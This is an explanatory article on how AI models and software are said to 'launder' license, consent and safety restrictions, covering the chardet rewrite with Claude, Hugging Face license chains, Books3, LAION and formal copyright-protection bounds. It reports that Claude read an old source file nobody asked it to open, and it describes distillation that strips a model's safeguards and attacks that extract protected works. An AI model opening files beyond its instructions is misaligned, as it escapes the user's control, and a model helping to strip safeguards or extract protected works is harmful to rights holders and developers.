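# AI models as intermediaries that remove legal and safety restrictions from data, code and capabilities

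## How a model can separate material from its restrictions

On 2 March 2026 a new version of chardet, a free Python library that detects which character set a text uses, came out under a new license. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, had rewritten it from scratch with Anthropic's language model, Claude. Earlier versions carried the LGPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to keep it under the same license. According to chardet's *Changelog* (2026), version 7.0.0 carries the MIT license, which allows almost any use as long as the license notice stays with the code. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original library, replied that the maintainers had no right to make the change. In *The relicensing of chardet*, Corbet (2026) thought that others would probably try the same thing, and that a court might eventually have to decide whether a language model can "launder source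 code in this way".

People have made similar complaints about books, rents, medical records and the abilities of AI models. In each case, they say that someone passes material that may be used only on certain terms through a model or a pricing program, then treats the output as free of those terms.

A constraint here is a legal, contractual or safety restriction on how people may use some material or capability, such as a copyright license, the terms of a patient's consent, or the limits a developer puts on a powerful model. Laundering means passing something through an intermediary so that its constraint no longer appears to apply. Calling something laundering is an accusation, and whether it is fair must be judged case by case. Provenance is the record of where data, code or a model came from and what it was derived from.

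### Origin is not in the bits

Many constraints depend on where a thing came from, which may not be apparent from the thing itself. The best-known statement of this problem, Matthew Skala's *What Colour are your bits?* (2004), predates language models by well over a decade. Skala used "Colour" to mean facts about a file such as who made it and what they copied it from. He borrowed the image from Paranoia, a game in which every object and person has a color-coded security clearance. These facts about a file matter a great deal to lawyers, but nobody can find them by inspecting it.

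Skala's first example was a friend's joke. The friend had "performed" John Cage's silent composition *4′33″* as an MP3 by running a piece of music through a software synthesizer with the volume at zero. The file was bit-for-bit identical to one made by compressing four and a half minutes of zeros, yet the friend insisted that only his was a recording of Cage. The claim is nonsense to a computer scientist, because identical files cannot differ. Lawyers, however, routinely make such distinctions. If two articles contain the same four-word sentence, one author may be a plagiarist and the other not, depending on how each came to write it.

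The example closest to the present subject is a program called Monolith. It combines two files with an operation called exclusive-or (XOR), which goes through them bit by bit and writes a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they agree. Suppose a copyrighted file C begins 1011 and a public-domain file P begins 0110. The mixed file M then begins 1101. Run the same operation on M and P and 1011 comes back:

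M = C ⊕ P, and M ⊕ P = C.

Neither M nor P looks anything like C. If P consists of randomly generated bits, someone who has only M learns nothing about C beyond its length. Monolith's website argued that M therefore did not belong to the owner of C, so that people could share M and P freely and rebuild C at home. Schneier (2006), in *Evading Copyright Through XOR*, predicted that this would fail in court. (Readers of his post pointed out that the website also called the program a philosophical experiment.)

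Skala argued that the case for Monolith mixes two sets of rules as convenient. It starts from a legal fact, that C is under copyright, then moves to a mathematical one, that M looks like noise, and draws a legal conclusion. Under the legal rules, M is still under copyright because someone made it from C. Programmers sometimes object that if copyright passes through XOR, the owner of one file owns every file of the same length, since XOR with some partner file will turn the one into the other. Skala replied, "You could create the file randomly, but you didn't."

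As Skala pointed out, a label recording a file's origin is just more bits and anyone can strip it off, so labeling files is not a reliable fix. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument for the messages a language model reads. If the same text could have come from either of two origins, the text alone cannot settle which one it came from, and anyone able to write the text can claim the more trusted origin. The remedy is a cryptographic code that depends on a key the writer lacks and is checked outside the text. That would establish who sent a message but not what material the sender used to make it, so someone who launders code could sign the result like anyone else.

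Monolith is also an easier case than a language model. XOR loses no information, so anyone who has P can recover all of C. A language model blends an enormous number of sources, and in general nobody can reverse the process to recover them. How much of any one source survives depends on training.

### What training keeps and what it drops

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. During training the software takes a passage, measures how badly the model predicted what came next, and nudges every parameter a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. In symbols, one step is

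θ ← θ − η∇L(θ; x),

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error on passage x, and η for a small step size. Developers repeat this over trillions of words.

The passage x affects θ only through the error it produced. θ does not record which file caused a given change, or that the file had license terms at the top. The terms are text too, so a model may become good at writing license notices, but training does not tie a notice to the code below it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) write in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* that generative models typically encode statistical patterns as parameters and do not store works verbatim. The word "typically" is needed because models do sometimes reproduce passages of their training data.

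Blanchard informally checked what this had done to chardet by asking Claude to describe the old library from memory, with no web searches or external commands. Claude gave a detailed account of its design, down to the pair of tables that track whether a byte sequence is valid in a given encoding. But it left out several components, got a confidence formula wrong, and made up names for internal states that the real code only numbers. Claude had recalled the design fairly well and the exact code less well, which matters because copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying idea.

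*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) defines distillation as training a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. The student's developer needs only the teacher's answers, not its parameters or training data. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges this, but accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic expects such copies to lack the original's safeguards. This is plausible because account checks and monitoring sit outside the model and are not copied to the student, and because whoever collects the answers chooses the questions. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and its post reports no tests of how the copies behave.

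Synthetic data consists of records or text that a model generates in place of collected originals. A synthetic face, for example, resembles faces in general but is not a photograph of anyone. Whitney and Norman (2024) observe in *Real Risks of Fake Data* that such data has to be similar enough to real data to be useful, but different enough to avoid whatever made the real data unusable. Often the obstacle was consent, which people give or refuse for their own records, but a synthetic record has no single person behind it to ask. Whitney and Norman worry that this weakens enforcement, because the US Federal Trade Commission has relied on missing consent in cases where it made companies delete models trained on improperly collected data.

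Some research hospitals already require less ethics review for studies that use synthetic patient records than for studies that use real ones. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis said that using synthetic records removed the need for ethics-board approval of each new study, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Washington University Informatics Researchers Describe Value of Synthetic Data*. Nature's *Synthetic data can benefit medical research — but risks must be recognized* (2025) reports that some other institutions now waive ethics review for this kind of research.

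Material can lose a caveat even without any training and when nobody wants the caveat removed. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave models sets of web pages about invented facts, with every page in a set tracing back to one weak source. Asked directly, GPT-4o judged 97 of 100 cases correctly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers described the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced that number to 3. Reliability warnings are quite different from licenses or consent forms, but the result does qualify Skala's pessimism about labels. Labels work well among parties who want to keep them, and his objection is about people who have a reason to remove them.

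A model's output can carry traces of the model that produced it, so "no trace of origin" is also too strong. Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to prefer owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student model on the lists. The student's rate of naming the owl as its favorite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%, though the numbers had no visible connection to owls. Giving a model the same lists in its prompt, without training on them, had no such effect, and the transfer worked only when teacher and student started from the same or closely matched base models. Statistical tests can sometimes link text to a model too. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents methods for attributing text to a particular model or its derivatives with a known rate of false alarms, while noting that the usual rules of thumb for spotting machine-written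 text are often unreliable. Both results link an output to a model, which is easier than linking it to a particular licensed file or patient.

Pricing software can separate data from its restrictions without using language. In its case against RealPage, which sells software for setting rents, the Justice Department alleged that the software took in confidential data from competing landlords and produced rental prices. The table compares this route with the other three.

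| Route | What goes in | Constraint it carries | What comes out | Who objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed code and text | Programs, books, articles | Copyright and license terms | New code or text, often without the notice | Authors and other copyright holders |
| Pricing decisions | Competitors' confidential prices and leases | Duty to set prices independently | A recommended price | Antitrust authorities, renters and other buyers |
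| Restricted models | A model's answers | Terms of use, regional limits, safeguards | Another model with some of the same abilities | The first model's developer, governments |
| Private records | Patient files, photographs of faces | Consent, privacy law, ethics review | Artificial records | People in the records, privacy regulators |

### Three tests, one library

Whether a restriction still applies after material passes through a model depends on the legal test. Under an output test, it applies only if the output resembles or reveals the input. Under a lineage test, it applies to whatever people derive from the material, even if the result looks nothing like the original. Under a conduct test, it depends on what people did and agreed to, whatever tool they used. Actual law mixes these tests. Mukherjee and Chang explain that a copyright plaintiff in the United States must show substantial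 similarity, which concerns the output, and also that the defendant had access to the work, which concerns its origin. They argue that this approach breaks down when developers train successive generations of models on the filtered outputs of earlier ones until no similarity remains, and they want a rule based on "*lineage* rather than *likeness*".

Chardet 7.0.0 does well on an output test. Blanchard ran a plagiarism detector over the new version and its predecessor and found a maximum similarity of 1.3%, all of it boilerplate. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, said in a comment reposted by Willison (2026) that he knew of nobody who had identified protected material from the old versions in the new one. Corbet doubts the measurement, because a translation of the library into another programming language would also show very low similarity, though most people would still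 call it derived.

The same release fails a strict lineage test. Claude's training data included the old chardet, and the session logs that Blanchard published show Claude reading old source files during the project, including an entire central file that he had not asked it to open. But if exposure in training is enough to fail the test, a model that has read most public code can't write anything free of other people's licenses. Programmers made the same complaint about XOR, but Skala's reply to them doesn't work here because the model did read the files.

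The evidence about Blanchard's conduct is more mixed. He started from an empty repository, told Claude to use no LGPL code, and blocked its first attempts to open the old source. But he also set out to get rid of the license, had known the old code for over a decade, and pointed Claude to several old files that he said were his own work. He says the process only approximated a clean room, in which the people writing the new code never see the original. Pilgrim thinks this settles the matter against Blanchard, who thinks a clean room is a means to an end and the finished code is what counts. Because they are applying different tests, more evidence about the code would not resolve their disagreement.

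### When the constraint really does end

People accused of laundering have sometimes done something legal that benefits others. Programmers have long written independent replacements for software they could not use on acceptable terms, as the GNU project did with Unix. Synthetic scans help train systems that read X-rays in places with too few radiologists.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to anonymous data, meaning data that does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. Methods such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change a program's output, can help make data anonymous. But the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted for consultation in July, state that whether data is anonymous may depend on who holds it. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines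 on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. For example, synthetic records could still be personal data for a hospital that can match them against its own patient files, but not for a researcher elsewhere with an identical copy.

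## How license terms disappear between datasets, models and applications

Chardet's maintainer deliberately replaced its old license, but on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and datasets, license terms more often disappear without an announcement. One example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can find sentences with similar meanings. Its Apache-2.0 license lets anyone use, alter and sell the work if they keep the license text and notices with it. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies 1,656 applications that use the model on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code.

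The tags on the Hugging Face page for *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* name 21 training datasets. According to Jewitt and colleagues, nine of these have no declared license, which by default leaves all rights with their creators. Three more have share-alike terms, which require anyone who adapts the material to release the result on the same terms. A developer who reads only the model's Apache label learns none of this. The tags also omit the largest source, a collection of Reddit comments. The longer model card, also on Hugging Face, lists about 726 million pairs from that collection among just over a billion training pairs.

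### Tracing 232,270 chains

To find out how common this is, Jewitt and colleagues assembled chains, each linking one dataset to a model trained on it and an application that calls the model. They linked datasets to models using the training data that publishers declare on Hugging Face. To link models to applications, they searched GitHub for model names and analyzed the code's structure to identify programs that actually call a model. They then used a scanning tool to identify each application's license. After they dropped models that no application called directly and chains with a license label they could not classify, 232,270 chains remained, covering 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications.

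These are counts of chains, and one application can be part of many. An application that uses MiniLM may produce 21 chains, one for each declared dataset, so that model alone could supply as many as 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. Popular models therefore have a large effect on the percentages, which do not measure the share of applications with a problem.

Jewitt and colleagues sorted the licenses into seven categories.

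| Category | Examples | What the terms ask |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache-2.0, BSD-3-Clause | Keep the license text and notices |
| Copyleft | GPL, AGPL | Put derived versions under the same license |
| Sharealike | CC BY-SA, LGPL, MPL | Much the same, with more room to combine the work with other material |
| ML License | OpenRAIL, Llama Community License | Avoid certain uses, and often pass the terms on |
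| CC-Restrictive | Creative Commons NonCommercial and NoDerivatives | No commercial use, no altered versions, or both |
| Public Domain | CC0, Unlicense | Nothing |
| Unknown | Blank, "unknown", "other" | Unclear |

They then measured two kinds of license change. "Unknown laundering" occurs when something with no declared license acquires a definite one further down the chain, and "Category laundering" occurs when one declared license category replaces another. Neither definition requires the change to be intentional.

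In 62.3% of chains, at least one dataset, model or application has no declared license. When the dataset has none, the model still has a definite license in 88.8% of chains. The top tenth of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of these changes from no license to a definite one. One of them, the photograph collection ImageNet-1K, is used by 243 models, 208 of which have definite licenses, and through them by 1,709 applications. Clarifying the terms of at most a few hundred datasets would therefore fix most cases, although there may be nobody who can license all the material in a dataset scraped from the web.

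The other 87,639 chains have a declared license at every step, yet 37.5% of them still lose at least one category. Most losses happen between dataset and model. Permissive licenses survive from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while every category with heavier obligations survives in under 7%. Share-alike terms, for example, reach the application in 739 of 15,678 chains. The image dataset wukong100m forbids commercial use and altered versions, and none of its 89 downstream models keeps those terms.

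The gap between 95% and 7% is less informative than it looks, because developers choosing licenses out of habit would produce similar figures. An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 91.1% of the application licenses in its chains were permissive. A developer who chose a license out of habit, without looking upstream, would therefore appear to preserve a permissive license about nine times in ten and would almost never preserve any other kind.

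Datasets and models often carry a permissive license label without meeting the license's conditions. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 96.5% of datasets and 95.8% of models labeled MIT, Apache or BSD lacked the license text that those licenses require people to pass on. When a model did include the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice. The researchers argue that reuse without these documents may fall outside the license.

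### Licenses that restrict what a model may do

Many licenses written for AI models restrict how anyone may use the model, commercially or not. These behavioral-use licenses may forbid surveillance or medical decision-making, for example. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) shows that open-use licenses are losing share of model downloads, mainly to licenses with acceptable-use policies, so behavioral-use licenses matter more than they used to.

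In the 2026 chains, these terms passed from dataset to model in 55.8% of cases but from model to application in only 4.2%. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a license with such terms, but 314 of the 321 applications that use it and declare their own license dropped them. Copyleft terms showed the reverse pattern, passing from dataset to model in 0.9% of cases and from model to application in 39.0%. Jewitt and colleagues attribute this to the tools that have warned programmers about copyleft code for decades, while no comparable tools warn them that a model's license prohibits surveillance.

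However, the 314 developers probably did not all break StarCoder's license. An MIT label on GitHub may cover only the code in that repository. A program that downloads StarCoder when it runs can be under MIT while StarCoder stays under its own terms. According to the 2025 audit, licenses of this type commonly allow this if the application includes the original terms, but comparing labels cannot show which developers included them. The count also depends heavily on the rules used. The audit's own rules flagged 35.5% of links between models and applications as violations, while a European Commission compatibility table, which leaves out AI-specific licenses, flagged 3.2% of the same links.

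Evidence from models built on other models avoids this objection, because a fine-tuned model (one trained further) is an altered copy of its parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The license changed in about 15% of the 320,065 parent-child pairs they could compare. Most changes were from restrictive terms, such as those of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to Apache, MIT and other open licenses. Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement, so an MIT label alone on a Gemma derivative is hard to defend. But about 85% of the pairs kept the parent's license, a much higher share than among the applications.

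All these studies compare labels, which do not determine anyone's legal position. Whether share-alike terms on a text bind a model trained on it depends on whether the model counts as an adaptation of the text, and this cannot be determined by counting labels. The 2026 chains also cover only models that declare their training data, which are about 7.1% of those on Hugging Face and mostly popular ones. Publishers who disclose their data may be more or less careful than the rest. The 62.3% figure may be too high because "Unknown" includes datasets marked "other", some of which may have good terms.

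### Carelessness or intent

Most of this looks like carelessness. In 24.9% of chains where the model had a license, the application had none. Someone trying to remove a model's restrictions would have little reason to omit a license, since an unlicensed application gives its users fewer rights than one under MIT. The 2025 audit also found that in 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, the developer could have complied by choosing a different license. The audit attributes this to convenience, limited awareness and platform defaults, although it did not survey the developers.

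For *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) read 337 license discussions on GitHub and found only 22 about whether a project's license was compatible with those of the models or datasets it used. They also reported 60 apparent conflicts to developers. Eleven developers agreed there was a problem, and eight of them fixed it. Nine disagreed, and 40 had not replied. The fixes suggest honest mistakes, but it is hard to conclude more when most developers had not replied. The nine disagreements may also reflect the study's strict test, which counts even an MIT-licensed program using an Apache-licensed model as a conflict.

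Laufer and colleagues think that the pull toward openness outweighs developers' fear of enforcement. License terms can therefore disappear without anyone planning it, and a developer who never checks the upstream license gets the same freedom as one who reads it and ignores it.

### Books3

Books3 is the best-known case of a dataset with an unfounded license label. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, converted 196,640 books from Bibliotik, a pirate library, into plain text for training language models. Books3 then became part of the Pile, a large training collection from the research group EleutherAI. The Atlantic's investigation, which Readwise's *Revealed* reproduces, found 33 books by Margaret Atwood in Books3 and at least nine by Haruki Murakami. Presser could not license any of the books, but Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for the_pile_books3* gives the license as MIT, while TensorFlow's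 catalog entry for the same data, *the_pile_books3*, lists "No known license".

The card does not read like an attempt at concealment. Its summary describes the dataset as containing "all of bibliotik", and most of its other fields, including the one for the data's source, are placeholders asking for more information. Anyone who read the page could have seen the problem, but a program that read only the license tag or a developer several steps downstream could not.

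Jewitt and colleagues count Books3 as an example of both kinds of laundering. The books acquired an MIT license label, and then companies released models trained on them, including LLaMA and BloombergGPT, under their own terms. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents rights holders, forced the dataset's withdrawal, saying that AI must not become "an opportunity to launder copyright infringement". The withdrawal did not affect models already trained on the dataset. Courts have since heard cases over the use of pirated books, notably Bartz v. Anthropic.

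### Andy Baio's charge of data laundering

In September 2022 Andy Baio, a programmer and blogger, accused technology companies of deliberately shielding themselves from accountability by funding universities and nonprofits to collect data and train models, then using the results commercially. He called this "data laundering".

Meta trained its video generator, Make-A-Video, on clips from the stock-footage company Shutterstock, which Willison (2022) made searchable in *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos*. Meta used material that others had scraped, but this example doesn't show that it paid them to do so. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, better fits the charge that companies fund others to collect data for them. A German nonprofit called LAION built the dataset and a university group in Munich developed the model, both with support from Stability AI, which then sold access to the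 result.

European lawmakers created an exception that lets research organizations copy works for automated analysis, with no opt-out for rights holders. Rights holders can opt out of a separate exception that covers commercial users, as heise's *AI Training* explains. So it can matter a good deal whether a company or a nonprofit does the copying.

Stock photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, whose dataset pairs 5.85 billion images with text, and lost in Hamburg in 2024. The court held that building a training dataset can count as research because it is a step toward later knowledge, and rejected his argument that LAION had commercial purposes, according to Bird & Bird's *Long awaited German judgment by the District Court of Hamburg*. It called possible use of the dataset by commercial companies "irrelevant", PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright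 Theft* (2024) reports. The appeal court agreed in December 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists a further appeal at Germany's Federal Court of Justice. That court took up the case in September 2026, according to *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026), and is due to rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

The appeal judgment weakens Baio's argument in one respect and supports it in another. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025), the judges also found that Kneschke had not shown that the opt-out covering his photograph was machine-readable in 2021. On that reasoning, a company could have copied the picture too, so LAION's nonprofit status did not affect the outcome. It would matter for a picture with a valid opt-out, which a nonprofit may copy for research but a company may not copy for its own commercial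 use.

Even then, the exception covers only the nonprofit's copying. LAION says it keeps only links to images, so a company that trains on them has to download its own copies and needs its own legal basis to do so. The term "laundering" therefore overstates the legal effect. Baio's point about accountability is stronger, because the company gets a finished index of billions of captioned pictures and the photographer's first lawsuit is against a nonprofit. German law denies the exception to a research organization if a company has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. But when the organization publishes its dataset for free, a company that paid for the work can use it without preferential access.

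## Rewriting licensed software with a language model

Rewriting a program changes the code itself, whereas a dataset with a false MIT label is unchanged, and anyone who traces it back can find the original terms. Copyright covers the code an author wrote but not what the code does, so a programmer who writes new code that does the same thing may have no obligations to the first author. Companies have rewritten software on this basis since the early 1980s, usually at great expense, and language models have made it cheap.

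### The clean room

In 1982 Compaq cloned IBM's BIOS, the built-in program that starts a computer and lets other software use the hardware. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) describes how one team of engineers studied the BIOS and wrote a specification, and another wrote a new BIOS from that specification.

The law firm Reed Smith calls the two groups in a clean room the dirty team and the clean team. The dirty team records what the program does but not how its code does it. The clean team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program using only that record. If the two programs still resemble each other, the cause should be the task itself or chance, and US law permits independent creation even of something identical. Copyright law does not require a clean room, but companies use one because it produces evidence that nobody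 copied the code, including documents written during the work.

Reed Smith gives the example of a bank that depends on an old COBOL program whose vendor has closed or keeps raising its fees. A clean-room rewrite can free the bank from the vendor, but it takes two teams, legal oversight, and months or years of engineering. For most companies it was cheaper to accept the license. This expense also protected copyleft licenses such as the GPL, because a company that disliked the terms could have written its own version but usually found it too expensive.

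### How courts compare two programs

The most influential American test for copied software comes from Computer Associates v. Altai, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1992. Computer Associates sold a scheduling program with a component called ADAPTER, which let the program run on different IBM operating systems. A programmer named Claude Arney left for Altai, took the ADAPTER source code, and used it for about 30% of an Altai component called OSCAR 3.4. The courts accepted that Altai's managers learned of this only when Computer Associates sued. The managers then locked the code away, kept Arney off the project, and had eight other programmers rewrite the component as OSCAR 3.5, which took about six months. Altai had to pay damages for OSCAR 3.4, and the appeal was about the rewrite.

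The court compared the programs in three steps:

1. **Abstraction.** The court breaks the older program into levels, from individual instructions, through the way modules fit together, up to its general purpose.
2. **Filtration.** At each level, the court sets aside whatever copyright does not protect. This includes choices that efficiency dictates, choices that outside factors dictate (such as the hardware or the need to work with other programs), and material in the public domain.
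3. **Comparison.** The court takes what is left and considers whether the newer program copies any of it, and how much the copied part matters to the older program as a whole.

The court found that OSCAR 3.5, which contained none of the ADAPTER code, did not infringe Computer Associates' copyright. Both programs requested similar lists of services, but the operating systems dictated those lists, and the court thought the shared organization too simple and obvious to matter much. Computer Associates got another chance to argue that Altai had misused its trade secrets, a claim that a clean rewrite does not settle.

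Under this test, a raw similarity score can mislead, because two programs may look alike only because the task leaves few choices, or may share a protected structure even though they have no line in common.

### Chardet in detail

Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 and left public internet life in 2011. Dan Blanchard has made every release since July 2012. Its license, the LGPL, kept chardet out of the standard library that comes with Python. Blanchard first publicly considered changing the license in 2014. In 2021 he wrote that he would relicense chardet if he could, but that it was based on LGPL code.

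According to Reed Smith, the rewrite with Claude took about five days. Blanchard wrote a design document, and Claude then worked through a detailed plan that began with the tests. Blanchard also had aims besides escaping the license. A reader who summarized the release notes beneath Corbet's article reported that the new version is about 30 times faster and that its accuracy on the project's test suite rose from 88.2% to 98.1%.

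Pilgrim objected that modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL, and that calling it a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the original. He added that using "a fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights. Blanchard conceded the exposure but relied on measurements of the finished code. The plagiarism detector JPlag found 1.3% similarity with the previous release and only 0.64% with version 1.1. Other releases scored around 80% to 93%.

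The high scores for other releases show that JPlag recognizes an ordinary revision of chardet, but not that it would recognize the same design in different code, such as the translation into another language that Corbet imagined. Chardet's history supports Corbet, because Pilgrim made the original by translating Mozilla's character detector into Python by hand, and Blanchard assumed in a 2021 comment that a translation inherits its source's license. The JPlag scores are therefore good evidence at the lowest of the Altai court's levels but weak evidence at the higher levels, where someone would have to compare how the two versions divide up the work.

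Filtration helps Blanchard, however, because it excludes facts, such as which byte sequences are valid in an encoding, and anything Pilgrim took from Mozilla. The new version also keeps the old function names so that existing programs still run. In Google v. Oracle, the US Supreme Court held that Google's reuse of a programming interface was fair use, though it left in place a lower court's ruling that such interfaces can be copyrighted. Pilgrim can probably claim much less than the whole library, and Richard Fontana makes a strong point that nobody has identified any of that claimable material in version 7.0.0. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the lawyer Meeker says Fontana's analysis is probably right on copyright.

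Willison tends to agree, but he noticed in the published plan that the old files Claude consulted included `metadata/charsets.py`, which lists character sets and their properties. The list is mostly facts, so a court might filter out nearly all of it. The finding is more damaging to Blanchard's account of the process, because he had said he started with "no access to the old source tree".

Releasing the rewrite under the old name, as the next version of the same program, also makes it hard to present as an independent work. Corbet thinks a new module called something like "detectchar" would have caused far less concern. The name doesn't affect whether the code is derived, though. Meeker treats it as a trademark matter, on which Blanchard may have a good claim after maintaining the program for so many years.

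### A clean team that has read the code

Corbet is sure that Claude trained on every earlier version of chardet. Willison thinks it very likely but notes that outsiders cannot confirm it. A human programmer who had studied the library could not join the clean team, even after forgetting most of the details, and by that standard neither could a model that trained on it.

Dividing the work between two sessions does not guarantee that the new code is written without knowledge of the original. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Open source maintainers need an answer to AI clean rooms* describes the usual method: one session of Claude reads the code and writes a specification, and another writes new code from it. The second session has no source code in its prompt, but it runs on the same model as the first, which may have learned some of the original code in training. A model is therefore less suited to writing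 a clean-room version of open-source software than of software whose source code is secret.

A model's exposure to a library in training only helps to establish access, not substantial similarity, and nobody has identified a copied passage in chardet like those the programmers complained about in Doe v. GitHub. A fairer test might compare the model's output with what it would have written had it never seen the library. Nobody outside Anthropic can run that experiment on Claude, but computer scientists have defined the idea mathematically.

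### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model p with a "safe" model whose developer trained it without a particular copyrighted work C. They call p *k-near access-free* if, for every such work, every prompt x and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

In words, p may be more likely than the safe model to give a particular answer, but by a factor of at most 2^k. Adding up the probabilities of all the answers that are substantially similar to C gives the bound that matters for copyright:

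p(copy of C | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(copy of C | x).

Suppose the safe model has a 2^−100 chance of producing something similar to C, the same as the chance of correctly guessing 100 coin flips in a row. With k = 20, the real model may be up to 2^20 (about a million) times as likely to produce it, so its chance is at most 2^−80, or about 8 in 10^25. Even a large k leaves the risk tiny if the safe model's probability is small enough.

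Training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive, so Vyas and colleagues propose training only two models. The developer splits the training data in half, puts each copyrighted work in only one half, and trains a model on each. A combined model then scores each possible answer by the lower of the two models' probabilities and rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. If only one model has memorized a passage, the other will usually give it a very low probability. The more similar the two models' answers are, the smaller k is.

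The bound is less useful when the safe probability is not small. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a prompt that says "print the following text" followed by the whole of C. The safe model would copy it too, so the definition allows the real model to do the same. They find this reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor for what people paste into it. The bound therefore does not protect code that a model reads while working, such as the character-set file that Claude opened.

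Programs also leave less room for choice than novels do. If the task leads every competent programmer toward a similar structure, the safe model might produce something similar with probability 2^−10. With k = 20, the bound becomes 2^10, or 1,024, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

### Where the bound breaks down

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proved that near access-free models can still reproduce their training data verbatim. One reason is that the bound applies to each prompt separately. For example, if a work is 100 bits long and the safe model outputs random 20-bit strings, the safe model has a 2^−20 chance of producing the work's first 20 bits. With k = 20, the real model can be up to 2^20 times as likely to produce them, so it can do so with certainty. It can do the same for each of the next 20-bit blocks, so a user can get the whole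 work in five prompts even though every answer satisfies the bound.

Cohen also proves that the combined model can reproduce a work from a prompt that describes it without quoting it. Suppose each of the two half-models keeps a hidden table that links the ideas in every work it has seen to the full text. When a user describes a work, the half-model that saw it assigns its text probability 1, while the other assigns every possible text at least a tiny probability. The lower of the two scores is then zero for every text except that work's, so rescaling raises its probability to 1. The theorem still holds because k can vary from prompt to prompt in this construction and is very large for this prompt. In Cohen's example, a request for rhyming advice about life's journey could return *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* in full.

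This matters for software because a clean-room specification describes a program's ideas without its code. Cohen's construction shows that a good specification and a model that satisfies the definition do not together rule out copying. The construction is artificial, though, and nobody builds models with such tables on purpose.

Experiments on image models offer some support. Cohen discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, who sent a protected model the same prompt many times and kept the image closest to a chosen target. This raised the rate of infringing images from 0.40% to 13.64% when the prompt was the target's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% when the prompt was specially optimized. The three researchers did not implement the protection exactly as Vyas and colleagues had defined it, so Cohen calls the results strong evidence of weakness but does not call them proof.

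Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, also object on legal grounds that someone who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that this defense would fail and concludes that any protection the definition gives comes from making similar outputs unlikely.

### Blameless users

Cohen's alternative, *clean-room protection*, considers what a person would produce using a model trained without a copyrighted work or anything derived from it. Let β be the highest chance that they would still produce something substantially similar to the missing work or to any other protected work outside the remaining data. A training method gives clean-room protection if everyone with a small enough β also has at most a small chance, κ, of copying when they use the real model.

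This is more favorable to Blanchard than the traditional method, because a user may know the original well and still not be at fault. People read books all their lives and mostly avoid copying them. Cohen admits to having no good argument that users of AI models can do the same, only a strong belief in being able to do so personally.

Cohen proved that differentially private training gives this protection if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given copyrighted work. In the simplest case,

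κ ≈ e^ε · N · β,

where ε measures how much influence one item can have on the model, and N is the number of copyrighted works from which the dataset draws. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, the model multiplies a user's risk by about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk of copying would need a β of about 3 in a billion. A novelist who accepts only one chance in a billion would need about 3 in 10^17. (Cohen's own figures for these two cases, 10^−6 and 10^−15, are looser than the formula allows.) Cohen guesses that a careful person can achieve something between one in a million and one in a billion, so even the toast is a stretch.

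Chardet would fail the golden-data condition badly because its releases are mostly near-copies of each other, and each one in a model's training data is another item derived from the same work. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and calls one large enough to train a general model from scratch "hopeless". There is also no way to check whether a user is blameless.

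Based on this theory, Cohen proposes that a model's provider should pay for infringement whenever the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts could inspect the data and testify about this, which is easier than working out what a user had in mind. Cohen does not say that current law works this way.

### Programs whose source is secret

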